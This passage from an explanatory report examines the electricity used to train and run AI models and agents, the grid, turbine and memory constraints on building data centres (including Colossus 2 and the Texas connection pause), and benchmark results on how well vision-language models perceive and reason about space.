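Other omissions favour the model. The comparison leaves out the energy used by the many people who wrote its training text. It also counts only the final training run, which is just part of developing a model. Ostrovsky reports that final runs accounted for less than a quarter of spending on research computing at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. If energy use is proportional to spending, a final run of 490 gigawatt-hours implies about 2,000 for the whole project. The comparison also ignores the many things that a person can do and Grok 4 can't.

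The ratio of 140,000 is therefore a poor measure of how efficiently machines learn. It does show that training a model with current methods takes far more energy than a single person's brain uses to learn, and that this is practical for developers only because so many people use the same trained model.

### What one request uses

Google published the most detailed measurement of a working chatbot in August 2025. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, recorded the power drawn by the machines that serve the Gemini assistant, including those running smaller models that sort and route requests. They added up the energy over a day or more and divided it by the number of prompts. The median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours:

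- 0.14 for the AI chips
- 0.06 for the ordinary processors and memory in the same machines
- 0.02 for idle machines that Google keeps ready for sudden demand or breakdowns
- 0.02 for cooling, power conversion and other overheads of the building

Counting only the chips, and only in the most efficient tenth of data centres, gives 0.10 watt-hours. A company could therefore more than halve its published figure without saving any electricity. Even the larger figure leaves out training, the user's device and the internet connection.

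To find the median energy per prompt, Elsworth and colleagues ranked Google's models by their average energy per prompt, then reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt. They chose this method because a few long prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy. The result describes typical use well, but multiplying it by the number of prompts would underestimate Google's total.

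In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025), Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft modelled large language models running on H100 chips and estimated a median of 0.31 watt-hours per query. They estimated that a billion queries would use 0.7 gigawatt-hours, more than twice the 0.31 gigawatt-hours they would use if each query used the median amount.

Estimates of the energy used by ordinary chat now agree fairly well. In *TokWatt*, Bahi (2026) collected 134 published estimates from 13 sources and adjusted them to include the whole server and the building's overheads, but not idle machines. Five estimates for typical commercial chatbots fell between 0.24 and 0.42 watt-hours. The often-repeated figure of 3 watt-hours dates from 2023 and relied on early assumptions about hardware. Longer tasks use much more energy, and the evidence for them is more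 limited.

| Task | Central estimate (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | Seven estimates, including Google's measurement |
| Question about a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 | Three estimates |
| Answer with extended reasoning | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | Nine of ten estimates from one modelling study |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 | One person's usage logs |
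| A developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 | Two people's usage logs |

### Long reasoning and agents

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each extra token takes energy. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured this energy on a server with two Blackwell GPUs running Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights. On mathematics competition problems, switching on extended reasoning raised the output from about 6,000 tokens to 10,500 and the energy from 50 to 87 watt-hours per problem, while the energy per token hardly changed.

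A fairly small model appears to use far more energy for a reasoning answer than Bahi's figure, 87 watt-hours compared with 4.7, mainly because its server worked on one problem at a time. When the server handled many chat requests together, the energy per token fell from about 30 joules to 0.92. At that rate, the same 10,500 tokens would take 2.7 watt-hours, close to the 3.9 that Oviedo and colleagues estimate for long queries. The 2.7 figure is probably too low, because long answers may not share a server as easily as short ones. Even so, laboratory tests without sharing can greatly exaggerate the energy a commercial service uses.

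Agents use more energy because they call the model repeatedly. Luo and colleagues gave their agent 50 software-repair tasks to do one at a time. The server drew 1,406 watts on average, and the GPUs drew only 785 of those watts, so measuring only the GPUs would have missed 44% of the energy. While the agent ran tests or searched files, the GPUs' draw fell from about 800 watts to 150, but the CPUs stayed busy. Each task used 830 watt-hours, equal to about 35 minutes at the server's average power. The agent used 63 times as much energy per output token as the shared chat service.

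An agent also has to process its growing record of the task at every step. In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather reports measuring this effect in his own work. Over eight weeks he typed 1,138 prompts into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. These led to more than 14,000 calls to the model, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. About 0.4% of those tokens were new output, and 96% came from rereading stored context. He estimates that the work took 170 kilowatt-hours, with a range of 70 to 330, or about 150 watt-hours per prompt.

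Hausfather's token counts are exact, but the energy per token is inferred. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, derived separate rates for each type of token from published estimates for chat. Bahi lists them as 1,950 watt-hours per million output tokens, 390 per million new input tokens and 39 per million tokens reread from storage. Applied to Hausfather's totals, these rates give about 190 kilowatt-hours, including 120 for rereading. The rate for rereading is based on the discount AI companies give on the price of reread tokens. If rereading actually uses a much smaller or larger fraction of the energy needed for new input, the total changes a great deal.

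### Running one agent continuously

These measurements can be used to estimate the power of an agent running continuously. The estimates below add 20% to the measured power for cooling and power conversion, and price electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The human wage is $25 an hour, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used as their limit on running cost. The first two rows use the server of Luo and colleagues, which drew 1,375 watts while handling about 20 chat requests at once. The last two assume a 230-kilowatt Rubin rack running a much larger model. A hundred agents per rack is a guess, since developers don't publish this number.

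| Set-up | Power per agent | Electricity per hour | Share of a $25 wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, 20 agents sharing a server | 83 W | 0.8 cents | 0.03% |
| Small model, one agent per server | 1.7 kW | 17 cents | 0.7% |
| Large model, 100 agents sharing a rack | 2.8 kW | 28 cents | 1% |
| Large model, one agent per rack | 276 kW | $28 | 110% |

Only an agent that occupied a whole rack of 72 GPUs would use electricity that cost as much as the wage. Hausfather's average of 3 kilowatt-hours a day, spread over eight working hours, is about 375 watts, between the first two rows even though he sometimes ran several agents at once. An agent with a server to itself would use 14,800 kilowatt-hours in a year of uninterrupted work, costing about $1,500, while a person working 2,000 hours at $25 an hour would cost $50,000.

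However, an hour of an agent's work isn't necessarily worth an hour of a person's. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) describes a measure called *energy per successful goal*, which divides the energy of all attempts, including failures, by the number of goals achieved. If each attempt takes one kilowatt-hour, including cooling, and one in four succeeds, each success takes four kilowatt-hours, which cost 40 cents. Ten minutes of a person's time to check the result would cost about $4. *Where Should Agents Live?* (2026) tested agents on infrastructure tasks and found that using more agents did not necessarily solve more tasks and could substantially raise the energy used for each one solved.

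### Electricity or hardware

Hardware costs much more than electricity. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million and assumes an electricity price of 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. At those prices, the run's 310 gigawatt-hours cost $25 million to $62 million, or 5% to 13% of the total, so doubling the price of electricity would raise the total by about the same percentage.

The share is similar for a rented chip. Epoch AI uses a rental price of about $2 an hour for an H100, and at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity costs 13 cents an hour. Electricity is a smaller share of what customers pay for AI models, because they also pay for research, staff and profit. The programmer Simon Willison reports that Couch's daily use of Claude Code equalled about 4,400 typical queries and would cost $15 to $20 at Anthropic's prices for developers. At 0.3 watt-hours per query, the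 electricity costs 13 cents, less than 1% of that price.

These figures weaken any claim that electricity will make general intelligence too expensive to run. An AI system would have to use about 150 times as much power as the small-model agent with its own server for its electricity alone to cost as much as a modest wage, and the chips would become unaffordable before then. Ostrovsky concludes that operators who can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power. They still have to find a supplier who can deliver it where and when they need it.

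### Why total use can rise as each request gets cheaper

The energy used by Google's median prompt fell by a factor of 33 between May 2024 and May 2025. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to better use of the machines. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that known improvements to models, software and hardware could still cut the energy of a query by a factor of 8 to 20.

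Total energy use rises despite efficiency gains if people make more requests or if each request does more work. Hausfather's average agent prompt used about 600 times as much energy as Google's median chat prompt. Even after another 33-fold improvement in efficiency, an agent prompt of that size would use 18 times as much energy as the chat prompt does now. Bahi calculates that if a billion people each asked 20 short questions and gave agents ten tasks a day, their requests would draw 63 gigawatts on average, about as much as all the world's data centres in 2026. If each person instead asked 20 short questions and got three reasoning answers a day, the requests would draw less than one gigawatt.

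In what economists call the Jevons paradox, greater efficiency makes a resource so much cheaper that total consumption rises. Hausfather argues that AI is an example, because the leading chips have become about 150 times as efficient since 2016 while the industry's electricity use has kept growing. Efficiency probably contributed to this growth, since few people would run agents all day at 2016 prices. But models also became far more useful, so demand would have grown somewhat even without cheaper computing.

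### What developers do not disclose

Among the sources Bahi reviewed, only Google, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI had published per-query figures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query without saying what the figure included. Mistral AI reported emissions and water use but not energy use. No company has published energy measurements for its leading agents, although these agents account for the highest figures in the table above. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference*, a November 2026 review, calls the energy use of agents "largely unexplored".

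Developers also keep secret how many requests a model answers before they retire it, and the training energy per request depends on that number. A model that answered a billion messages a day for a year would spread 490 gigawatt-hours of training energy over 365 billion messages, adding 1.3 watt-hours to each. That is several times the energy used to generate the answer. With a tenth as many messages, training would add 13 watt-hours to each. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper from the carbon-accounting company Watershed, calculated the emissions of a hypothetical corporate customer without this figure. Training made up 32% to 56% of the total, depending on the assumed number of tokens.

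The white paper suggests that companies would benefit from publishing more energy data, because outside tests often miss the savings from sharing machines and overstate the energy of a query by 4 to 20 times. That may be true of chat, where Google's figure was lower than many estimates. For agents, outsiders cannot tell whether the published estimates are too high or too low, because companies have not disclosed the energy needed to reread stored context.

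## Electricity supply for AI data centres

AI developers can usually afford their electricity, but a data centre can't open until a grid or a power plant is ready to supply it. In many places, getting that supply takes longer than constructing the building. The wait has clearly delayed individual sites, but there is much less evidence that it has slowed AI development as a whole.

### How much data centres use

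The table gives estimates from *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation. The estimates cover data centres of every kind, including those that host websites and company records.

| Year | World (TWh) | United States (TWh) | China (TWh) | Installed capacity, world (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 360 | 154 | 84 | 83 |
| 2024 | 416 | 183 | 102 | 97 |
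| 2025 | 485 | 224 | 117 | 114 |

Data centres' electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, an increase of 69 terawatt-hours, of which the United States accounted for 41. Use at data centres designed for AI grew by 50%. Data centres still used only slightly more than 1.5% of the world's electricity.

Nobody meters this total, so the IEA models it from server shipments, and it describes the data on the industry as patchy. Using 485 terawatt-hours in a year means drawing an average of 55 gigawatts, or 48% of installed capacity. Average use is below capacity because operators leave room for growth and keep spare equipment in case of failure.

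The IEA also tracks the largest AI sites by satellite, and its World Energy Outlook 2026 covers 93 of them, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Their "inferred potential capacity" grew tenfold in 24 months, reaching 17 gigawatts in September 2026. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* puts the starting figure at under 2 gigawatts. The IEA's wording suggests that the 17 gigawatts is an estimate of what the buildings could draw, not measured consumption. The IEA's April report gave a slower rate, with capacity somewhat more than tripling in 18 months, whereas steady tenfold growth over 24 months would mean more than a fivefold rise in 18. The two figures cover different periods and perhaps different sites, but both describe very fast construction during a supposed power shortage.

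### Why a grid can have spare energy but no room

Data centres need firm power, which the supplier can guarantee at a given place at any hour. Suppose a grid's power plants can dependably deliver 95 gigawatts, and customers use 55 gigawatts on average and 90 on the hottest afternoon. New data centres drawing a constant 10 gigawatts would raise the peak to 100, 5 more than the plants can deliver, even though the plants could generate far more energy over a year than customers use.

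Existing power plants could supply the same data centres if they halved their use during the 50 hours of the year when the grid is most strained, which would reduce their annual electricity use by 0.3%. The data centres would also need power lines with enough spare capacity to deliver that electricity. Any new plant would have to open by the time the chips arrive, so one that opens in 2031 would be too late for chips arriving in 2027.

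More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects worldwide, including wind farms, solar farms, batteries and data centres, are stuck in grid connection queues, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The agency estimates that more flexible connections and better use of existing lines could allow up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects to connect in the near term. If that is even roughly right, much of the shortage comes from power lines and connection rules, and new power plants are only part of the remedy.

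### From application to connection

Texas publishes unusually clear data on its queue. A large data centre there goes through roughly these steps:

1. The developer applies for a connection, proves that it controls the site and discloses any duplicate requests elsewhere in the state.
2. It puts up financial security. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) gives the amount for the first group study as $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a one-gigawatt site.
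3. The grid operator, ERCOT, studies whether the grid can carry the load safely and which upgrades it would need.
4. The developer signs a contract. Under a standard contract proposed in November 2026, it would pay the full cost of its connection equipment and a minimum bill that depends on the peak demand it reserves.
5. The utility builds the substations and lines.
6. ERCOT approves switching on.

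The IEA gives typical waits for most of what such a project needs, and Tom's Hardware gives a rough figure for transmission lines.

| Item | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Data centre | 1–2 years |
| Transformer | 2–3 years |
| Gas turbine | About 5 years |
| Grid connection | Up to 5–10 years in many places |
| Transmission line | 3–5 times as long as some very large data centres |

These waits partly overlap, since a developer can order transformers while engineers study the grid. They also depend on how many other customers are applying for connections. ERCOT's queue for large users grew from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to more than 230 in January 2026 and 474 by August. Texas's record demand is 91 gigawatts, set on 22 July 2026 (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*).

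Most of the projects in that queue will probably never be built. In September, ERCOT conditionally put 66 gigawatts of requests in its top tier and 128 in a second tier for further study, and excluded 302 from its first group study, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. The size of a queue is therefore poor evidence of how much power AI needs. Speculative requests still delay genuine ones because engineers have to process both.

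### Colossus 2

In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. It belongs to xAI, which SpaceX now owns. A gas plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, powers the data centre.

xAI had already used gas turbines to avoid a long wait. The IEA describes a Tennessee project, evidently the first Colossus, that installed more than 400 megawatts of turbines in 2024 and 2025. The operator scaled them back when a 150-megawatt grid connection and a battery of the same power became available.

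The best public account of when xAI installed the turbines for Colossus 2 comes from a lawsuit. The NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April 2026 for running the Southaven plant without the air permits that federal law requires. *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) summarises the complaint, which alleges that xAI installed the turbines between 1 August and 18 December 2025, and that at least 27 were on the site by April, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts. If so, xAI built a medium-sized power station in four and a half months, while other buyers were waiting about five years for new turbines.

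Those turbines could supply only about half of Epoch AI's figure for the site, even with all of them running. The rest must come from the grid or from equipment that the complaint doesn't cover.

The speed came partly from the turbines' legal status. They sat on flatbed trailers, and in July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator wrote that it understood they would be "mobile" and "temporary". xAI argued that they therefore needed no permit. Regulators approved permits after a single public hearing in February 2026, according to CNA's *NAACP sues Musk's xAI, alleging illegal operation of gas turbines*.

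The neighbours' main complaint is air pollution. Lawyers for the NAACP estimate that the plant could emit more than 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides, 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of cancer-causing formaldehyde a year. The court has made no finding on the plaintiffs' estimates, and actual emissions depend on how hard the turbines run.

The Justice Department sided with xAI. In October 2026 it asked the court to declare that the department could end the lawsuit (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). On 30 October the judge let the case go ahead and rejected the argument that the turbines were mobile. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law, or whether the turbines must stop while the case continues. If xAI loses, other developers will find its method hard to copy.

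### The Texas pause and other restrictions

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection to the Texas grid. The same day, ERCOT, the grid operator, stopped its first group study and stopped giving data centres of 75 megawatts or more approval to switch on. On 21 September, Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres.

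Campaigners found in October that the Texas regulator was still clearing some construction permits during the permit pause, and the regulator then suspended those permits, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. Normal reviews resumed on 16 November. The first permit after that seems to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project, according to Kern (2026) in *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*.

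The pause on grid connections matters more, and as of 28 November there was no public sign that it had ended. ERCOT's audit reports are due on 10 December. Abbott lost the 3 November election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January and has promised to keep approvals paused until legislators pass new laws.

Construction hasn't stopped. Oracle said on 10 September that it had received six of the eight buildings at its large AI campus in Abilene, and Epoch AI puts the six at 618 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates the other two came online around 1 November, though Oracle hasn't confirmed this. The pause therefore seems to have hurt projects still awaiting approval more than this one, which was already far along.

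Sites that generate all their own power may be exempt from the Texas pause on grid connections, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). The pause, meant partly to protect residents, could therefore encourage more gas plants like the one in Southaven.

In the second quarter of 2025, local opposition in the United States blocked or delayed 20 data centre projects with an estimated value of $98 billion, according to figures the IEA cites. That total includes both abandoned and postponed projects, so it doesn't show how much capacity the country lost. Singapore imposed a national moratorium on new data centres in 2019 but has since invited applications for 200 megawatts of capacity.

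### Ways around the wait

The most common plan for powering AI data centres is on-site gas. About 180 gigawatts of gas plants linked to data centres were planned in the United States in August 2026, according to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, a Turkish report on the World Energy Outlook. The world's leading turbine makers can produce 50 to 60 gigawatts of turbines a year for all customers, so supplying these plants would take their entire output for more than three years. The IEA checked 50 gigawatts of planned on-site plants by satellite in February 2026. Work had not begun on 75% of that capacity, and about 5% was complete or nearly so, the same share as a year earlier.

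A site without a grid connection needs spare turbines. If a one-gigawatt data centre has ten 100-megawatt turbines, each of which works 95% of the time, all ten are working only 60% of the time. With twelve turbines, at least ten are working 98% of the time, and with fourteen, 99.96% of the time, or all but about four hours a year. These figures assume that turbines fail independently, but one broken gas pipeline could stop them all. The IEA similarly estimates that a one-gigawatt site without a grid connection needs 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of turbines.

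The spare equipment makes the electricity expensive. The IEA estimates a cost of $180–220 per megawatt-hour with less reliable turbines, which work 85% of the time. Large customers in the cheapest American states pay about $60 per megawatt-hour for grid power. For a one-gigawatt site running at 70% of capacity on average, the difference is $0.7–1.0 billion a year. But a site of that size costs $40–50 billion, including its chips. If $30 billion of that is computing equipment that loses its value evenly over five years, leaving it idle for a year wastes $6 billion. Developers who already have their chips can therefore save money by buying the expensive electricity instead of leaving the chips idle.

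Batteries can respond to jumps in demand that are too fast for turbines. The IEA cites a data centre block whose demand rose from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second when its chips started work together. A 50-megawatt turbine that can add half its capacity in a minute would need almost a minute to catch up. A battery could supply the shortfall with about 0.2 megawatt-hours. Data centres had around 5 gigawatts of dedicated battery storage in 2025, in addition to their ordinary emergency supplies. Batteries can also power a site during a short peak in grid demand, but they have to recharge afterwards.

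Flexible demand is cheaper because it needs no new power plant, but so far there are more rules for it than measured results. Texas already requires large new users to accept being cut off in an emergency. An AI developer could pause a training run for a few hours much more easily than it could turn away customers.

Data centre operators had conditional agreements for 45 gigawatts of small modular reactors by early 2026, up from 25 at the end of 2024, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The agency expects the first of these reactors around 2030. Microsoft has a contract for 835 megawatts from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which the owner aims to restart in 2027. Amazon has contracted for up to 1,920 megawatts from the Susquehanna plant, which is already running, so the deal adds no power to the region's supply.

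Gigawatt-scale data centres in orbit will not help developers who are waiting for a grid connection today, because orbital data centres have barely reached the testing stage. In November 2025 the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single NVIDIA H100 chip. Sunlight in orbit delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need about 2.9 square kilometres of solar panels at 25% efficiency. It would also need the 2.2 square kilometres of radiating surface calculated earlier.

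### Memory chips

Developers also face a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts. Making it requires three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as making ordinary memory. A leading GPU system had less than 150 gigabytes of it in 2023, and the IEA expects more than 1,000 by 2027. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks. Bringing a new chip factory into operation takes about two years, so the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. War in the Middle East has also disrupted supplies of helium, which chip factories use for cooling.

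Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that memory production can support at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027. Data centres of all kinds, including their cooling and other equipment, added 17 gigawatts in 2025. Memory production therefore allows faster growth than in 2025, but extra electricity can't raise the 25-gigawatt limit.

Power shortages are local, so a developer can avoid one by building elsewhere, but the memory shortage affects every developer at once. Memory is therefore probably at least as serious a limit on worldwide growth as power until late 2027. After that, power could become the tighter limit, because turbines and grid connections can take much longer to obtain than a memory factory takes to build.

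### Whether power has delayed a frontier model

Some of the evidence for a power shortage comes from people who benefit when others believe in one. Since late 2022, the market value of companies that make large gas turbines and grid equipment has grown by a larger percentage than that of AI companies. The IEA describes a "scarcity mentality" in which buyers rush to place orders early, which lengthens the wait for everyone. Only about 10% of the turbine capacity that American buyers ordered in 2025 was explicitly for powering data centres directly. ERCOT's order to stop approvals and the satellite images of empty building sites are stronger evidence than sellers' warnings or executives' forecasts.

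That stronger evidence is about delays to sites, and none of these delays is known to have postponed a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). The illustrative training run described earlier needs 140 megawatts for 145 days, and Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts, could supply the same energy in about 22 days. A developer short of power can also put training first and let customers wait, so a shortage would probably lead to slower services and usage limits before it delayed a new model.

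A power shortage could still slow research in ways outsiders wouldn't see. For example, developers could run fewer experiments before a final training run and not announce it. Clear proof would be a developer postponing a training run because it had chips in storage but no power to run them.

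## How well models see and reason about space

The second premise of the perception argument is that current AI systems perceive space poorly. This was clearly true of the best models in 2024. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had matched the human score on questions about two-dimensional layouts and came within five points of it on questions about three-dimensional scenes. But it still made far more mistakes than people when recognising and counting objects, and it judged depth less accurately than a model built only for that task.

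### Tests from 2024 to early 2026

In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) tested four leading models on BlindTest, a benchmark of seven tasks that use only simple shapes, lines and letters. In one task, the model has to say whether two coloured lines, each with a single bend, cross never, once or twice. The four models averaged 57% accuracy, while guessing would be right a third of the time. In another, the model has to name the letter circled by a red oval in the word "Subdermatoglyphic", and the average accuracy was 79%.

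The models averaged 58% across all the tasks, compared with 24% for guessing. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 78%. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues expected humans to score 100% but did not measure this, though few people would have trouble with the questions.

The models had trouble when shapes touched, overlapped or lay close together. With more space between the shapes, some models were almost 100% accurate, and Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy at counting overlapping circles rose by 63 percentage points on simplified images. Standard benchmarks had not revealed this weakness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 90.8% on a well-known set of questions about charts, yet it miscounted the crossings of two lines a quarter of the time.

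BLINK, another benchmark from 2024, consists mostly of questions about photographs. In its relative depth task, for example, the model judges which of two points is closer to the camera. *Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features* (2024) describes the tasks as a significant challenge for models, although people can solve them "within a blink". *BLINK-Twice* (2025), a later benchmark with a similar aim, found that models still often stopped at a surface impression of the image. Step-by-step reasoning helped only partly, because it depended on that first impression.

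*Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models remember rooms. Its benchmark, VSI-Bench, has more than 5,000 questions about 288 videos filmed in homes, offices, laboratories and factories. One question is how far the keyboard is from the TV, in metres. Nobody can answer that exactly, so the scoring uses ten margins of error, from 5% to 50%, and gives 10% credit for each margin the answer falls within. If the true distance is 3 metres, an answer of 3.5 is off by 17%, which is within seven of the margins and earns 70%.

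People scored 79% on a sample of 400 questions, 33 points more than the best model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both scores varied widely by type of question. People scored between 94% and 100% on questions about the layout of a room or the order in which things appeared, but they were much worse at estimating sizes and distances, where the models came closer to them. Seven of the 12 open-source models did worse than a program that always gives the most common answer to each type of question.

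*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, January 2026) examines visual reasoning "beyond language", in which a model gets little help from what it has learned from text.

### Six systems compared in September 2026

*Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison, testing six general-purpose systems on 34 capabilities using 55 benchmarks. The systems were GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. All six received the same instructions and images. The benchmarks include BlindTest, BLINK, VSI-Bench and BabyVision, but the paper groups its main results by capability, so they don't show how much scores on each of the older tests have risen.

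The table gives some of the results for which a human score exists, in per cent.

| Capability | GPT-6 Astra | Best of the other five | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text in images | 98.1 | 97.5 | 98.0 |
| Understanding documents and charts | 92.8 | 91.7 | 89.3 |
| 2D spatial reasoning | 96.0 | 89.1 | 95.8 |
| 3D and multi-view reasoning | 89.6 | 77.2 | 94.1 |
| Visual logic | 81.1 | 67.5 | 87.0 |
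| Video understanding | 74.3 | 75.6 | 82.6 |
| Telling similar things apart | 86.1 | 77.0 | 96.5 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 80.3 | 94.0 |
| Recognition | 77.0 | 72.7 | 98.9 |
| Finding a described object in 3D | 73.8 | 63.1 | 95.0 |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 23.1 | 82.0 |

Human scores exist for 16 of the 34 capabilities, and the best model equals or beats them on five. Astra's spatial reasoning results matter most for the perception argument, because spatial reasoning is the ability critics most often say models lack. But these results come from only one model. On 3D and multi-view reasoning, which involves combining several views of a scene, the next best system was 17 points behind people and Gemini 3.1 Pro was 27 points behind.

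Astra is surprisingly weak at recognition for a system that reasons so well. It got 23% of the recognition questions wrong, about 21 times the human error rate of 1.1%. In counting, it made about three times as many mistakes as people.

In 3D grounding, the model is given a description of an object and must place a three-dimensional box around it. Rasheed and colleagues count the box as correct if the volume it shares with the true box is at least a quarter of the volume the two cover together. This standard is lenient. For an armchair that fills a one-metre cube, a box of the right size could be half a metre off to one side and still pass, because the boxes would share 0.5 of the 1.5 cubic metres they cover. Astra still failed 26% of the time, compared with 5% for people.

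### General models and specialists

For many capabilities, Rasheed and colleagues also compared the general systems with a specialist model.

| Task | Measure | GPT-6 Astra | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in a picture | Score | 89.1 | 78.4 |
| Outlining objects in a picture | Score | 81.3 | 77.0 |
| Outlining objects throughout a video | Score | 84.5 | 91.0 |
| Locating people's joints | Score | 75.2 | 83.6 |
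| Finding described objects in satellite images | Score | 26.4 | 75.5 |
| Restoring damaged photographs | Decibels (higher is better) | 17.7 | 30.7 |
| Estimating depth | Error (lower is better) | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Reconstructing a scene in 3D | Error (lower is better) | 1.40 | 0.61 |

Astra is good at working out what an object is and roughly where it is, but does worse on tasks that need precision to the pixel or centimetre. Its error is 1.4 times the specialist model's for depth and about 2.3 times for scene reconstruction. In photo restoration, where Astra writes the instructions and a separate image model carries them out, the squared error is about 20 times the specialist's, a difference of 13 decibels. In one dark photograph of a bowling alley, the system brightened the picture convincingly but turned four pins into five and changed the lane number. A casual user might not mind such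 invented details, but they could be dangerous in a medical scan.

Some of the wins over specialists are less impressive than they sound. Astra beats the specialist at detecting objects in 3D, but only by 17.3 to 16.8 out of 100, so neither is good at it. The "specialist" that all six systems beat at 3D grounding is Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older general-purpose model. The 27-point lead over that model is evidence that general systems are improving fast, but not that they have overtaken specially built ones.

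A general system can also call on a specialist model. Rasheed and colleagues report that a segmentation model, which outlines objects, can help a general system count them, and a depth model can help it compare distances. If AGI may use tools, a weakness in measuring depth is a poor argument against it, because a program that does the job better already exists. The general system would still have to know when to use the tool and notice when the output was wrong. A fair comparison with people under the procedure of Burnell and colleagues would give them the same tools.

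### How far to trust the comparison

Rasheed and colleagues took the human scores from the benchmarks rather than testing people themselves. The test-takers may have been experts on one benchmark and students on another, and they may have answered only a sample of the questions. On medical understanding, for instance, people scored 45.5 and Astra scored 86.0, a gap that is hard to interpret without knowing who took the test. Astra's 0.2-point lead in 2D spatial reasoning is too small to show that it is better than people, but it is good evidence that the two are close.

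The scores also come from the strongest suitable reasoning settings. More reasoning cost up to 13.22 times as much as low effort, sometimes for only a small improvement. Letting Astra use tools for counting and reading text added only 4% to 20% to the cost. An architect who wants one plan checked could easily pay for the strongest setting, but that setting may be too slow or expensive for a machine that has to interpret its surroundings continuously.

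Several figures differ between the study's text and its table. In video segmentation, Astra is 6.5 points behind the specialist in the table, while the best system is 7.9 points behind in the text. The human score for finding a described object in a flat image is 96.2 in the table and 96.0 in the text, and the reference score for video understanding is 71.5 in one and 73.3 in the other. The figures here are from the table. None of these differences changes whether Astra is ahead or behind.

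### Predicting the result of an action

Most of these tests use questions about a scene as it is. *SpaceCast-Bench* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can predict what a scene would be like after a change they never see. In one example, an envelope is under a book, and a cup is on the book. A robot retrieving the envelope has to foresee that sliding the book will also move the cup.

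The benchmark has 3,862 questions about 182 scanned indoor scenes, at three levels:

- Static questions are about the scene in the photographs.
- Local questions are about the scene after someone moves, turns or removes one object.
- Global questions are about the scene after the whole layout has turned.

In most task types, no single photograph shows all the objects in the question, so the model has to connect several views. A program worked out the correct answers from the 3D scans, and at least two people checked each question. The change alters the right answer in 2,217 of the 2,494 local and global questions, so a model that ignored the change and described the original room perfectly would get only 11% of these questions right.

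People scored 87.2% overall and random guessing 25.9%. The best of 21 models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 58.0%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash at 56.7% and Qwen3.7-Plus at 55.3%. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 38.3% and GPT-5.4 37.7%. Adjusting for lucky guesses widens the gap between people and the best model. On a scale where 0% is random guessing and 100% is a perfect score, people score 83% and Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 43%.

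Gemini 3.5 Flash scored about 67% on static questions and 69% on global ones, but only 45% on local ones. Imagining an entire room rotated was apparently no harder for it than reading the room as photographed, but it made far more errors when it had to imagine a single chair being moved. Experiments that give models extra information about the scene help to explain these failures.

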